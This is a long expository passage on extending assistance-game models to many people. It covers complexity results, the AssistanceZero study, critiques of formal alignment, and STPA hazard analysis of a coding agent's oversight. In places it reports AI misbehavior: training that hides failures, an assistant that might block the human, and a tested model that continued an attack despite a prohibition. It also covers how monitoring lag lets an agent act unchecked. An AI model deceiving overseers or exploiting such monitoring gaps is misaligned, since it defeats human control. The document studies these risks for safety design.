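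Designers who test a language model in a new setting should keep the test cases out of any later training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test scenarios can make misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. If developers do train a model on the cases it failed in a new workplace, they need different cases from that workplace to find out whether the training worked.

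## Counting the cost in computation and communication

A model that includes everyone who matters is of little use if nobody can solve it. Some additions to the assistance game require almost no extra computation or communication, but with others, the theorem that makes the two-agent version attractive no longer holds.

### Hidden information

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes one decision-maker who acts step by step in a world she cannot fully see. Each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward, and she then receives an observation that gives a clue to the new state. She needs to remember only her belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and she updates it after each observation. Solving the POMDP means finding the best action for every belief.

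A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has several agents who share one reward, but each acts only on its own observations. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) treats the ordinary POMDP as the special case with one agent.

Adding a second agent greatly increases the computation required. Suppose two agents each have two actions and privately receive one of two signals after each step. A policy specifies an action for every sequence of signals an agent might receive. Over three steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, so each agent has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. Over five steps there are 31 choices, so each agent has more than two billion possible policies. The exponent roughly doubles with each further step.

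Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the problem's size:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Such algorithms count as efficient.
- NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some of them have no efficient method of solution.
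- NEXP contains the problems whose solutions may take exponential time even to check.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that Dec-POMDPs with a fixed number of steps are NEXP-complete for two or more agents. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all such problems, even if P equals NP.

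An assistance game has two decision-makers with one reward and different information, so it is a Dec-POMDP. Fortunately, it is an unusually simple one.

### The imagined coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game with state set S and parameter set Θ reduces to a POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states. They use a method from control theory that replaces the two players with one imagined coordinator, who sees only what both players can see:

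1. The coordinator knows the state of the world and all past actions but not θ, so it starts with the prior over θ.
2. It gives the robot an action and gives the human a plan, which names an action for every value θ might have.
3. The human looks up her own θ in the plan and takes the action listed there.
4. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every value of θ for which the plan listed a different one.
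5. It issues new instructions based on the updated belief.

In the office-supplies game, suppose that θ has ten equally likely values: 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Under the best plan, the human makes two staples for the four lowest values, one of each item for the middle two, and two paperclips for the four highest. If she makes two staples, the remaining values of θ average 0.2, and the coordinator has the robot make 90 staples. The two rounds are worth 69.08 on average, compared with 69 if she demonstrated as an expert and 51.5 if the robot learned nothing from her.

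The reduction works because the only private information is θ, a single parameter that never changes and is known only to the human. The robot knows nothing that the human does not, so the coordinator's belief about θ is the robot's belief. In a general Dec-POMDP, each player keeps collecting private observations, and the coordinator has to allow for every history each of them might have. With two possible signals per step, each player has 1,024 possible histories after ten steps, which makes more than a million pairs.

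There are few hidden states, but the coordinator has many options. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans for the human at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem may still be very challenging, partly because there are so many plans.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor without giving up the optimal solution. Its method relies on the human having full information. Once we fix how the robot will respond to each action, we can find the human's best action separately for each θ. That takes 3 × 10 = 30 evaluations instead of a search through 59,049 plans.

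### More people who share a payoff

Suppose N people work with the robot, each with a private θ, and everyone still receives the same reward. They might be a team filling one large order, where each member knows what one customer wants. If they all see the state and one another's actions, the coordinator can give each person a plan, and the reduction still works, with |S|·|Θ|ᴺ hidden states. For 100 states, ten parameter values and three actions per person, the numbers grow as follows.

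| People | Hidden states | Combinations of plans at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 59,049 |
| 2 | 10,000 | about 3.5 billion |
| 5 | 10 million | about 7 × 10²³ |

Part of this growth is avoidable. If the customers' wishes are independent and nobody observes the reward during play, one customer's actions reveal nothing about another's θ. The coordinator can then keep a separate belief about each customer. For five customers, this takes 50 probabilities instead of one for each of the 100,000 combinations.

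Choosing the plans is still difficult because the best plan for one member depends on the others' plans. Malik and colleagues' shortcut does not carry over directly, since it requires a human who knows everything, and no member of the team knows the others' parameters.

The reduction to a small POMDP fails if the members also learn things privately as they work, for example from phone calls with their customers. The coordinator must then track their histories, and the model is a general Dec-POMDP again. A common response is to limit each agent's memory. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* represents policies as small controllers with a fixed number of internal nodes, which replace the full history.

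*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world, its observations depend only on that part, and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. Two people who work at separate benches and share a bonus could meet these conditions, but a robot and a porter who share a hallway could not, because each can block the other. Giving the agents a definite goal to reach does not by itself make the problem easier.

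### A neighbor with a known cost

A third party adds the least computation and communication when he makes no strategic choices and the modeler knows what he loses. For the neighbor who loses 0.4 per staple, the modeler subtracts 0.4 times the number of staples from the reward. This adds no hidden states or actions to the game.

The model requires more computation if it has to include more about him. If his loss could have any of ten values, the number of hidden states grows from 1,000 to 10,000, and the modeler would still have to find out separately which value is right. If the robot had to keep track of where he was on a grid of 25 cells, there would be 25 times as many world states.

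Even when a cost is known, adding it to the robot's reward keeps the model simple only if the user's reward includes it too. Suppose the user has θ = 0.3, cares nothing for her neighbor and reports θ to a robot that counts his loss as fully as her gain. If she is honest, the robot makes the mixed batch, worth 50 to her. If she reports 0.26, the robot calculates that 90 staples are worth 30.6 to her and her neighbor combined and the mixed batch only 30, so it makes the staples and she gets 63. The game still has only two decision-makers, but they no longer share a payoff because the modeler added the neighbor's loss to the robot's reward and not to the user's.

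### When payoffs diverge

The coordinator maximizes one number and relies on everyone to follow its plans. A user who has a different goal can gain by ignoring her plan, and so can a provider that earns a commission. There is then no single best set of policies, so the modeler has to look for equilibria.

A game can have several equilibria with very different outcomes, as Pinter's economy of firms and AI agents did, so a guarantee has to state which ones it covers. Even one Nash equilibrium, the standard kind, is hard to compute. The problem is complete for a complexity class called PPAD, and researchers doubt that any efficient algorithm exists for it. Finding the best equilibrium is also intractable in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues trace this result to 1989 work by Gilboa and Zemel. They note that it extends to games in which the players share a payoff, so finding the best way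 to cooperate can be hard even then.

If a theorem holds for every equilibrium, there is no need to compute one to apply it. The market alignment results for users of competing providers hold for every equilibrium, but they still assume that the providers somehow reach one.

More often, modelers avoid equilibria by fixing how people behave. If the robot can reliably predict what each person will do in each situation, it faces an ordinary POMDP, whatever those people want. This makes almost any widening of the model manageable, but it treats the people as part of the dynamics. The solution is a best response to the predicted behavior, and its guarantee no longer holds if people behave differently, perhaps because they have noticed how the robot responds to them.

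### The cost of reaching agreement

The parties also have to exchange enough information to understand one another. In the assistance game, this can take only a few steps. A human with three actions can signal any of 3³ = 27 values of θ in three steps, which is more than enough if θ has ten possible values. Five people could do this in parallel, and the total number of signals would grow only in proportion to the number of people. But this assumes that everyone is honest and already understands the code.

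In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies communication between agents that may start from different priors. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each task has up to D possible states, and each objective scores every state between 0 and 1. The agents have different information, exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

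The main analysis makes generous assumptions. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, messages arrive intact, and nobody misleads anyone. Even so, for some objectives and priors, every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

M·N²·log(1/ε)

bits. Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement within on the order of

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²)

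messages. Going from 2 agents to 10 multiplies the minimum by 25. In the second formula, it multiplies the last term by 5⁷ = 78,125. The true cost of agreement lies somewhere in this wide range. For a narrower class of methods, in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the agents first construct a common prior, Nayebi proves a higher minimum that also grows with D.

The time bound for Nayebi's method grows much faster, exponentially with D, when computing power is limited and the agents learn about one another by sampling. For two agents with a common prior who need to agree on a single objective, with ε and δ both equal to 1/2, the formula gives more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one method, and it includes a requirement that the agents' messages be hard to distinguish from those of perfect reasoners. It does not show that two agents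 need that many steps.

A separate result does give a minimum number of samples for methods that rely on this kind of sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a very rare state, they may need on the order of eᴰ samples to discover the difference. For D = 20, eᴰ is about 485 million. Nayebi concludes that developers should choose a small set of objectives and focus their checks on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, since they cannot cover every state evenly.

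Whether encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, as the paper describes it, depends on how many values there are. The minimum resources required are proportional to M, the number of objectives, so ten times as many objectives require at least ten times the resources, which a developer might well manage. The requirement becomes prohibitive if the list of objectives is exponentially long.

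Agreement in this sense also does not resolve conflicts of interest. Sara and Peter could agree exactly on what each batch is worth to each of them and still want different batches. The bounds measure only the computation and communication they need to reach that agreement.

### One human and one machine can be hard enough

The two-agent version of a model is not always tractable, which makes it harder to reject a wider model on computational grounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study the repeated game in which the human's preference can change from round to round, and compare what the players earn with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. An efficient algorithm can guarantee about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of that benchmark over many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could solve every problem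 in NP efficiently. Most computer scientists think this is false.

The proof uses games in which the human's action only sends a signal and does not directly affect the reward. Suppose there are six equally likely preferences and the robot can make three batches. Batch A satisfies preferences 1, 2 and 3, batch B satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and batch C satisfies 2, 3, 4 and 5. The human has only two signals, so the players can use only two batches. If they start with C, which satisfies the most preferences, and then add A or B, they cover five of the six, whereas A and B together cover all six.

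Anyone can check every pair when there are three batches, but with 100 batches and 20 signals there are about 5 × 10²⁰ selections. Choosing a limited number of sets to cover as many items as possible is called the maximum coverage problem. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage, and this limit also applies to the assistance game.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide algorithms that match the limit for a human and an assistant who learn separately. The assistant has to see the reward after each round, which a real user might not provide. The preferences also have to be set in advance. If they can depend on the players' past actions, there is a game with three preferences and two human actions where any pair of learning algorithms can fall short of the benchmark by at least one sixth of the maximum reward per round, however long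 they play.

The games in the proof are hard because the human has too few signals. When her actions can distinguish every goal, the problem can be easy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which one action reveals the goal and a short calculation solves the whole game exactly. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Placing the next block at the side is the only efficient move toward the first shape, but either the side or the top works for the second.

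Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 1/4 that the person wants the first shape, and she places her block at the side. A robot that expects only efficient behavior raises that belief to just 0.4, so it builds the second shape. A robot that expects her to teach infers that she would have used the top if she had wanted the second shape, so it is immediately certain that she wants the first. If she does intend to teach, this more sophisticated reading of her action also makes the game easy to solve.

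### Ten to the power of 400 goals

Worst-case results do not show how well approximate methods work in practice. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a building game based on Minecraft. The human knows which house she wants, and the assistant has to work it out while helping her build it. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

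The researchers first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, but it barely helped. Because the assistant did not know the goal, its early attempts to place blocks were mostly wrong, and it learned to do almost nothing. To reduce the noise in training, the researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own changes. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building and doing the work itself. A shortcut that makes a model easier to solve can reintroduce the misalignment that the common payoff was meant to prevent.

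Their new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network in AssistanceZero has four outputs:

- a first guess at which actions are promising
- an estimate of how much reward will follow
- a prediction of the goal
- a prediction of what the human will do next

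The search uses the two predictions to simulate how the game might continue. The goal prediction gives a probability for each block type at each location. This replaces a belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses with about 11,000 numbers, much as a coordinator could keep separate beliefs about the members of a team. However, separate probabilities cannot fully record that certain blocks tend to go together.

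In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human placed or broke from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO built 7 percent.

The assistant also needed a model of human behavior to train against. Simulated players that only maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions poorly. The researchers got better results by combining search with imitation of five people they had recorded over 18 building sessions.

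They then tested the resulting assistant with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. Participants did not know which assistant they had. On average, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator at 1.7, and the human expert at 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Some were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them.

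This is good evidence that a vast set of possible goals does not by itself make an assistance game impractical. However, the algorithm finds a best response to a fixed model of the human, not the best pair of policies, so the theorems about optimal pairs do not apply to it. The study was also small, and each game had one user and no bystander. In principle, a designer could add a second person by training the network to predict that person's actions too, but would need data on how the two people behave together and would have to decide how to weigh their rewards.

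### Inferring what several people want

Some problems in which players' payoffs diverge can be solved efficiently. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) assume that the players' observed behavior is an equilibrium and look for payoffs that would explain it. They set this up as a contest between two imagined players, one who chooses the payoff parameters and another who looks for an observed player who could gain by acting differently. If no such player exists, the parameters explain the behavior.

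Inferring players' preferences from an equilibrium can be much easier than finding the equilibrium. If Peter may choose any batch and picks 90 paperclips over the mixed batch, then 90θ must be at least 50, so his θ is at least 5/9. Each alternative he turned down adds one simple condition. A second person adds her own conditions but doesn't increase the number of his. Goktas and colleagues prove that their method runs in polynomial time for a large class of games, including games played over many steps with finitely many states and actions. The method requires payoffs that can be calculated or simulated and that depend on the parameters in a sufficiently regular way.

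The method recovered buyers' valuations well in artificial markets. It also predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard statistical method for forecasting from past values.

An efficiently computed answer may still be uninformative. Payoffs of zero for everyone would make any behavior an equilibrium, so the modeler has to restrict the possible payoffs in advance. When Sara and Peter report their preferences to a shared robot, Sara's best report is 0 whether her true θ is 0.1 or 0.3, so no method can determine from the report alone which value is true. Goktas and colleagues also solve only the inference problem. Someone who knows everyone's payoffs still has to work out what the robot should do, and for whom.

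### What each addition costs

The table assumes that the modeler starts from a game with one human, one machine and a common payoff.

| Addition | What survives | What the modeler loses | Usual approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party with a known cost and no strategic choices | The reduction, with no new hidden states, if the user shares the cost | The common payoff, if she does not | Treat the user's behavior as fixed |
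| A third party with an unknown cost | The reduction, under the same condition | A small state space, and any evidence from his actions | Ask him, or use a general measure of harm such as lost empowerment |
| More people with private parameters and a shared payoff | The reduction and a single optimum | A manageable size, since hidden states multiply with each person | Keep a separate belief about each person |
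| Private observations during play | A single optimum | The reduction to a small POMDP; the general problem is NEXP-complete | Limit each agent's memory, or look for parts of the task that do not interact |
| Users or firms with diverging payoffs | Equilibria, in standard finite games | The single optimum and the reduction | Predict how the others will behave and compute a best response |
| Agreement among many agents on many objectives | A method that reaches agreement, if the agents are honest and rational | Cheap communication, in the worst case | Use fewer objectives and check the most dangerous situations first |

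## Deciding what to leave outside the model

One reason to stop widening a model is that a wider model takes more computation. Some critics also argue that certain interests do not belong in a payoff function, even when they would be easy to add. If they are right, someone has to look after those interests by other means.

### What a payoff leaves out

To explain the formalism trap, Selbst and colleagues name three properties of concepts such as fairness that a formula tends to lose:

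- Procedure: US law forbids an employer to fire someone because of her race, but the employer may be free to fire the same person for another reason. The outcome is identical.
- Context: people draw distinctions between one another all the time, and only knowledge of a particular society shows which distinctions are wrongful.
- Contestability: courts, legislatures and campaigners keep changing what counts as fair, so anyone who fixes one definition in code takes a side.

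The 80 percent ratio in US employment law shows how much a formula can leave out, because it is only the first step in a legal argument. An employer whose hiring test falls below the ratio can reply that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less.

The shared office robot example has the same problem. The mixed batch is worth 50 each to Sara and Peter whether they voted for it or a supervisor imposed it, so a reward that depends only on the pile is the same in both cases. A modeler can partly fix this by recording in the state whether a vote took place and rewarding the robot for respecting it. But if Mina says she should have had a vote too, someone has to decide whether she is right before anyone can write down the reward.

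### Hard choices

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) raises a related objection to machines that learn human preferences. It distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the machine has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard. The reward parameter θ represents normative uncertainty. Watching people for longer can reduce that uncertainty, but it cannot resolve indeterminacy, because there is no agreed standard to learn.

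Dobbe and colleagues also borrow the idea of parity from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if they matter about as much as each other but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls a decision between such options a hard choice. She had a single decision-maker in mind, but they apply the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

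An ordinary reward function cannot represent parity. It gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If they are equal, any bonus, however small, breaks the tie. When the office robot's estimate of θ is exactly 5/9, 90 paperclips and the mixed batch are both worth 50, so one extra paperclip would decide between them. But a hospital torn between patients' privacy and faster care would still be torn if care became one second faster. Some formal models allow for a person who cannot rank two outcomes, but she still has to choose between them.

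Dobbe and colleagues describe four dilemmas that developers face along the way:

- Inclusion and resolution: involving enough people makes a decision legitimate, but the group still has to reach one.
- Leaving out and misrepresenting: a model may omit something people want to debate, or represent it in a way that closes the debate.
- Verification and validation: a system has to meet its written specification and also behave safely in actual use.
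- Exit and voice: people need to be able to leave a system, and to change it if they stay.

They want developers to create channels for dissent at each stage. If people still disagree about what the model should represent, developers should keep open the option of not building the system.

Selbst and colleagues think that designers fall into the solutionism trap by starting with a model and adding social context piece by piece, which never leads them to ask whether to build anything. In the pretrial case, asking this would mean comparing a risk score with the existing human process and with policies that make the score unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with nonviolent crimes.

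Selbst and colleagues argue that adding detail cannot fix a model when people still disagree about the goal or when the setting is too complex to compute or observe. They warn that when designers lack the information they need, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better.

### From one level to the next

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more broadly against relying on alignment. He says that the target is poorly defined, that nobody can guarantee a system will meet it in open-ended use, and that meeting it would not make society safe. The last claim bears most directly on widening the model. In his view, alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned machines can form a harmful group, and an aligned group can still do harm once it interacts with people and institutions. Alignment therefore has to be established again at each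 level.

For example, suppose the maintainers of a public software project can review 20 proposed changes a week, and 50 users each have an agent that sends two useful ones a week. The backlog grows by 80 changes a week, even though every agent is honest and does what its user wants. Real projects face this imbalance. *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports such projects, reports that AI tools produce code in seconds but people still have to read, understand and evaluate each change.

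Großmann's evidence includes the AI consultancies that served clients better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. He also cites simulations by De Marzo and colleagues in which pressure to conform drove a population of agents toward the opposite of their individual default positions. He concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

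The backlog does not depend on that evidence, and one such case is enough to refute the inference from "each agent serves its user" to "the agents together do no harm". Good properties can still carry over. Under market alignment, for instance, a user who consults several biased providers can do almost as well as a user with a loyal one. A modeler who claims that a result holds at the next level has to state and check the conditions that make it hold.

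The argument applies to institutions too. A review board with sensible rules can still make bad decisions when it deals with companies that have learned to satisfy it. Großmann accepts that safety work never ends. He calls for continuous monitoring instead of one-time certification, and wants the people who deploy agents or give them resources to remain identifiable and accountable.

### Why some interests belong in the model anyway

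An interest that a designer leaves out of the objective has no weight in the machine's decisions, as with the bystander's interest in the grid experiments. An institution can protect an omitted interest only if the institution exists, learns of the problem and has the power to act.

Critics of technical alignment sometimes overlook this step. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) say in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* that technology-first methods fall into the framing trap because they neglect the role of democratic institutions in ethical deliberation. The criticism is fair when a developer treats raters' preferences as "human values", and LaCroix likewise looks to governance to decide whose interests count. But a regulator cannot enforce a duty to be "safe" until someone specifies what would breach that duty.

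A speed limit shows how a formal rule can coexist with disagreement about it. It reduces a long dispute about safety and convenience to one number that the police can enforce. The dispute can still continue, because legislators can change the number and drivers can challenge tickets in court. The critics have a stronger case when a company picks the number privately and nobody else can change it than when they object to numbers as such.

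### Hazard analysis

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have methods for including organizations in an analysis without giving them payoff functions. One is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts use it to look for accidents caused by interactions between parts as well as by parts that break. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a system could cause losses even if every AI in it operated exactly as trained.

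Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI coding agent inside a frontier AI company. They modeled a generic company from public documents. The method has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as losing control of the company's code. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss in bad conditions, such as safeguards that do not match what the model can do. Turning a hazard around gives a constraint: safeguards must match the model's capabilities at all times.
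2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can direct whom and what information comes back. Here a safety team and a software engineer can both stop the agent, the agent changes the code, and reports flow back up.
3. List the unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts ask whether harm could follow if someone fails to give it, gives it when they should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. One result was that the safety team might stop the agent only after it had done damage.
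4. Look for causes. The stop command could come late because the company's approval procedure is slow, or because a warning waits in a queue.

The stakeholders have to agree on which outcomes are unacceptable, but not on how many units of one loss equal a unit of another. The results can still be precise. A stop command works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out < time until harm

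In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modeled, the main monitoring happens after a session ends, and a person sees a flagged case roughly 30 minutes later. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour session, a person might not see it for about eight and a half hours, unless another safeguard blocked it first.

They also used a related method to read the published safety frameworks as design documents. The frameworks describe four important tasks without naming anyone to do them: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the model, and reporting incidents. They name someone who may expand deployment before a full audit, but no one who may reduce it. Companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders cannot check this.

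The researchers used a third method to look for ways ordinary work could weaken good controls. For example, when a company upgrades its model, its monitors may still suit the old one. The researchers inferred this from how the work fits together and did not confirm that it happens in practice.

STPA requires a lot of labor and judgment, and different analysts would draw different control structures. Carlucci and colleagues used one instance of a language model to generate about 250 possible causes and another to group them into some 30 types. This saves time but introduces a new source of error. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that perform hazard analysis, and identifies dangers such as releasing a report with unresolved errors.

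A greater limitation is that all six losses in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis belong to the developer, including loss of revenue, reputation and control over its own systems. The researchers treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder to keep the analysis manageable. If the agent harmed the maintainer of an outside project, the harm would count only as damage to the developer, perhaps to its reputation. STPA can include the maintainer's loss, but only if someone lists it in the first step.

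### Reward reports and ways to object

A hazard analysis may stay inside the company, but *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a public document that records what a system optimizes and how that changes over time. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimization, the system's relation to institutions, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance.

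The section on institutions largely serves as a boundary check. In it, designers state which interests the system affects, and which parties it deals with whose interests they do not intend to consider. They also state whether and how people can contest a decision. The maintenance section lists events that require designers to revisit the report, which could include a demand for an audit from a group with the power to demand one. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it.

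Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, to write a sample report. It raises questions that a description of the model alone could leave out, such as which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion paper, expresses the hope that such reports will eventually support certification and give agencies a paper trail on design choices they are currently excluded from.

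Designers write these reports themselves, however, and can fully answer the question about recourse with "none." The report would then disclose the lack of recourse without providing any.

Selbst and colleagues sketch a fuller remedy for pretrial risk scores. Developers would make the model interpretable, and the court would give defense attorneys a formal chance to contest a score before the judge. An attorney could point to errors in the data or to something unusual in her client's situation. A challenge can affect the decision because the judge must listen to the attorney and can depart from the score.

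Without such a process, people find other ways to object. The Danish hospital workers who locked robots in rooms made their frustration clear, but not what they wanted changed. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish between exit and voice. If a user can leave, the operator has a reason to listen to her complaints. The porters could not leave the hallway they shared with the robots, so they needed a stronger voice.

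### A rule for sorting interests

A modeler can sort the interests on her list with three questions, in this order:

1. Do people dispute who has the right to decide? If so, leave the matter to a process outside the model, and name that process.
2. Would it be wrong to trade this interest for a large enough benefit? If so, set a fixed limit.
3. Can someone measure the interest, and do the people concerned roughly agree on its weight? If so, put it in the payoff.

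An interest may pass the first two questions but fail the third because nobody has measured it yet. A cautious temporary limit is then safer than an invented weight. The result of an outside process can also enter the model later. For example, once a project has voted to accept ten changes a week from agents, that number is an ordinary constraint.

The payoff should include reviewers' time. Suppose an accepted change saves the user 60 minutes, a review takes a maintainer 20 minutes, and the maintainer accepts the change with probability p. A two-agent model leaves out the maintainer's time, so under it the agent should submit whenever p is above zero. If a maintainer's minute counts as much as a user's, the agent should submit only when 60p > 20, or p > 1/3. If the project counts its volunteers' minutes double, the threshold rises to 2/3. Counting what the project gains from an accepted change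 would lower the threshold.

An agent needs a limit that rules out deceiving a maintainer, whatever the task is worth. If it only loses 100 points for deception, it will deceive him whenever the task is worth 120. An instruction is not enough to enforce the limit, since the model in the UK AI Security Institute's test sometimes continued its attack even after a direct prohibition. The operator should also withhold the means of deception, for example by giving the agent a single labeled account and no way to create others.

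It is up to each project whether to accept work from agents at all. Godot Engine's *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) announced a ban on autonomous agents in the project, which makes software for building games. It also said that people with three or fewer accepted changes would need permission before proposing new features. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports that AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, accepts agents' changes but blocks any that fall short of its testing requirements. AutoGPT now almost never gets changes that don't work, but it does get working changes that don't fit its plans, so the maintainers still have to decide where the project should go.

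### A boundary statement for a coding agent

The following statement is for a hypothetical agent that fixes bugs in public software projects when users ask it to. One company operates the agent, using another company's model. The numbers are illustrative, and a real operator would replace them with its own measurements.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | In projects that allow agents, each submission is expected to save its user more time than it costs the maintainers, compared with submitting nothing |
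| Not claimed | That the project, its other contributors or the public are better off |
| In the payoff | The user's time and the maintainers' review time, minute for minute |
| Fixed limits | One account, labeled as an agent; no pressure on maintainers; no access beyond what the project grants; no submission that fails the project's tests |
| Predicted, with no weight of their own | The maintainers' decisions to accept or reject |
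| Outside, and who answers for them | Other contributors waiting for review: the maintainers. People who run the software: the project's security team. The model provider's commercial interests: the operator, through its contract. Other companies' agents: the site that hosts the project |

The second part ties each assumption to a sign of failure and to someone who can act on it.

| Assumption about the setting | Sign of failure | Who acts, and how |
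|---|---|---|
| The project accepts work from agents | Its policy changes or a maintainer objects | The operator's engineer on duty blocks submissions to that project within an hour |
| Maintainers accept more than a third of submissions and take 20 minutes over each | They accept ten or fewer of the last 30, or reviews take longer | The operator stops submitting there until it has new estimates |
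| The maintainers can keep up | The backlog grows four weeks in a row | The maintainers set a cap, and the operator applies it to all its users together |
| The project's tests catch serious faults | An accepted change causes a failure or a security flaw | The security team removes the change; the operator checks similar changes elsewhere |
| The limits hold for the current model | The provider upgrades the model, or the agent breaks a limit | The operator's head of safety stops the agent everywhere until new tests are complete |

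The cap has to cover all the operator's users, because 50 people who each stay within a personal limit can still flood a project. The head of safety needs the authority to stop the agent without the sales department's consent. Otherwise the statement would repeat the fault in the published frameworks, where someone can expand deployment but nobody is clearly responsible for cutting it back.

These signs are meant to appear before a project closes to outsiders. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, describes how three projects responded to too much poor AI-generated work. cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended a program that had paid people $86,000 over six years for reporting flaws. The founder of tldraw, a drawing tool, said he would automatically close all changes submitted by outsiders. Ghostty, a terminal program, began permanently banning people who submitted bad AI-generated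 code. Closing a project to all outsiders also excludes people who never used an agent.

Maintainers did not choose the agent and may never see this statement, so its protections depend on whether they can reach the operator. Each submission should include the address of a person who can stop the agent. The operator could also agree to commission an outside audit if any three projects complain, and to publish the findings and any changes to the statement in its reward report.
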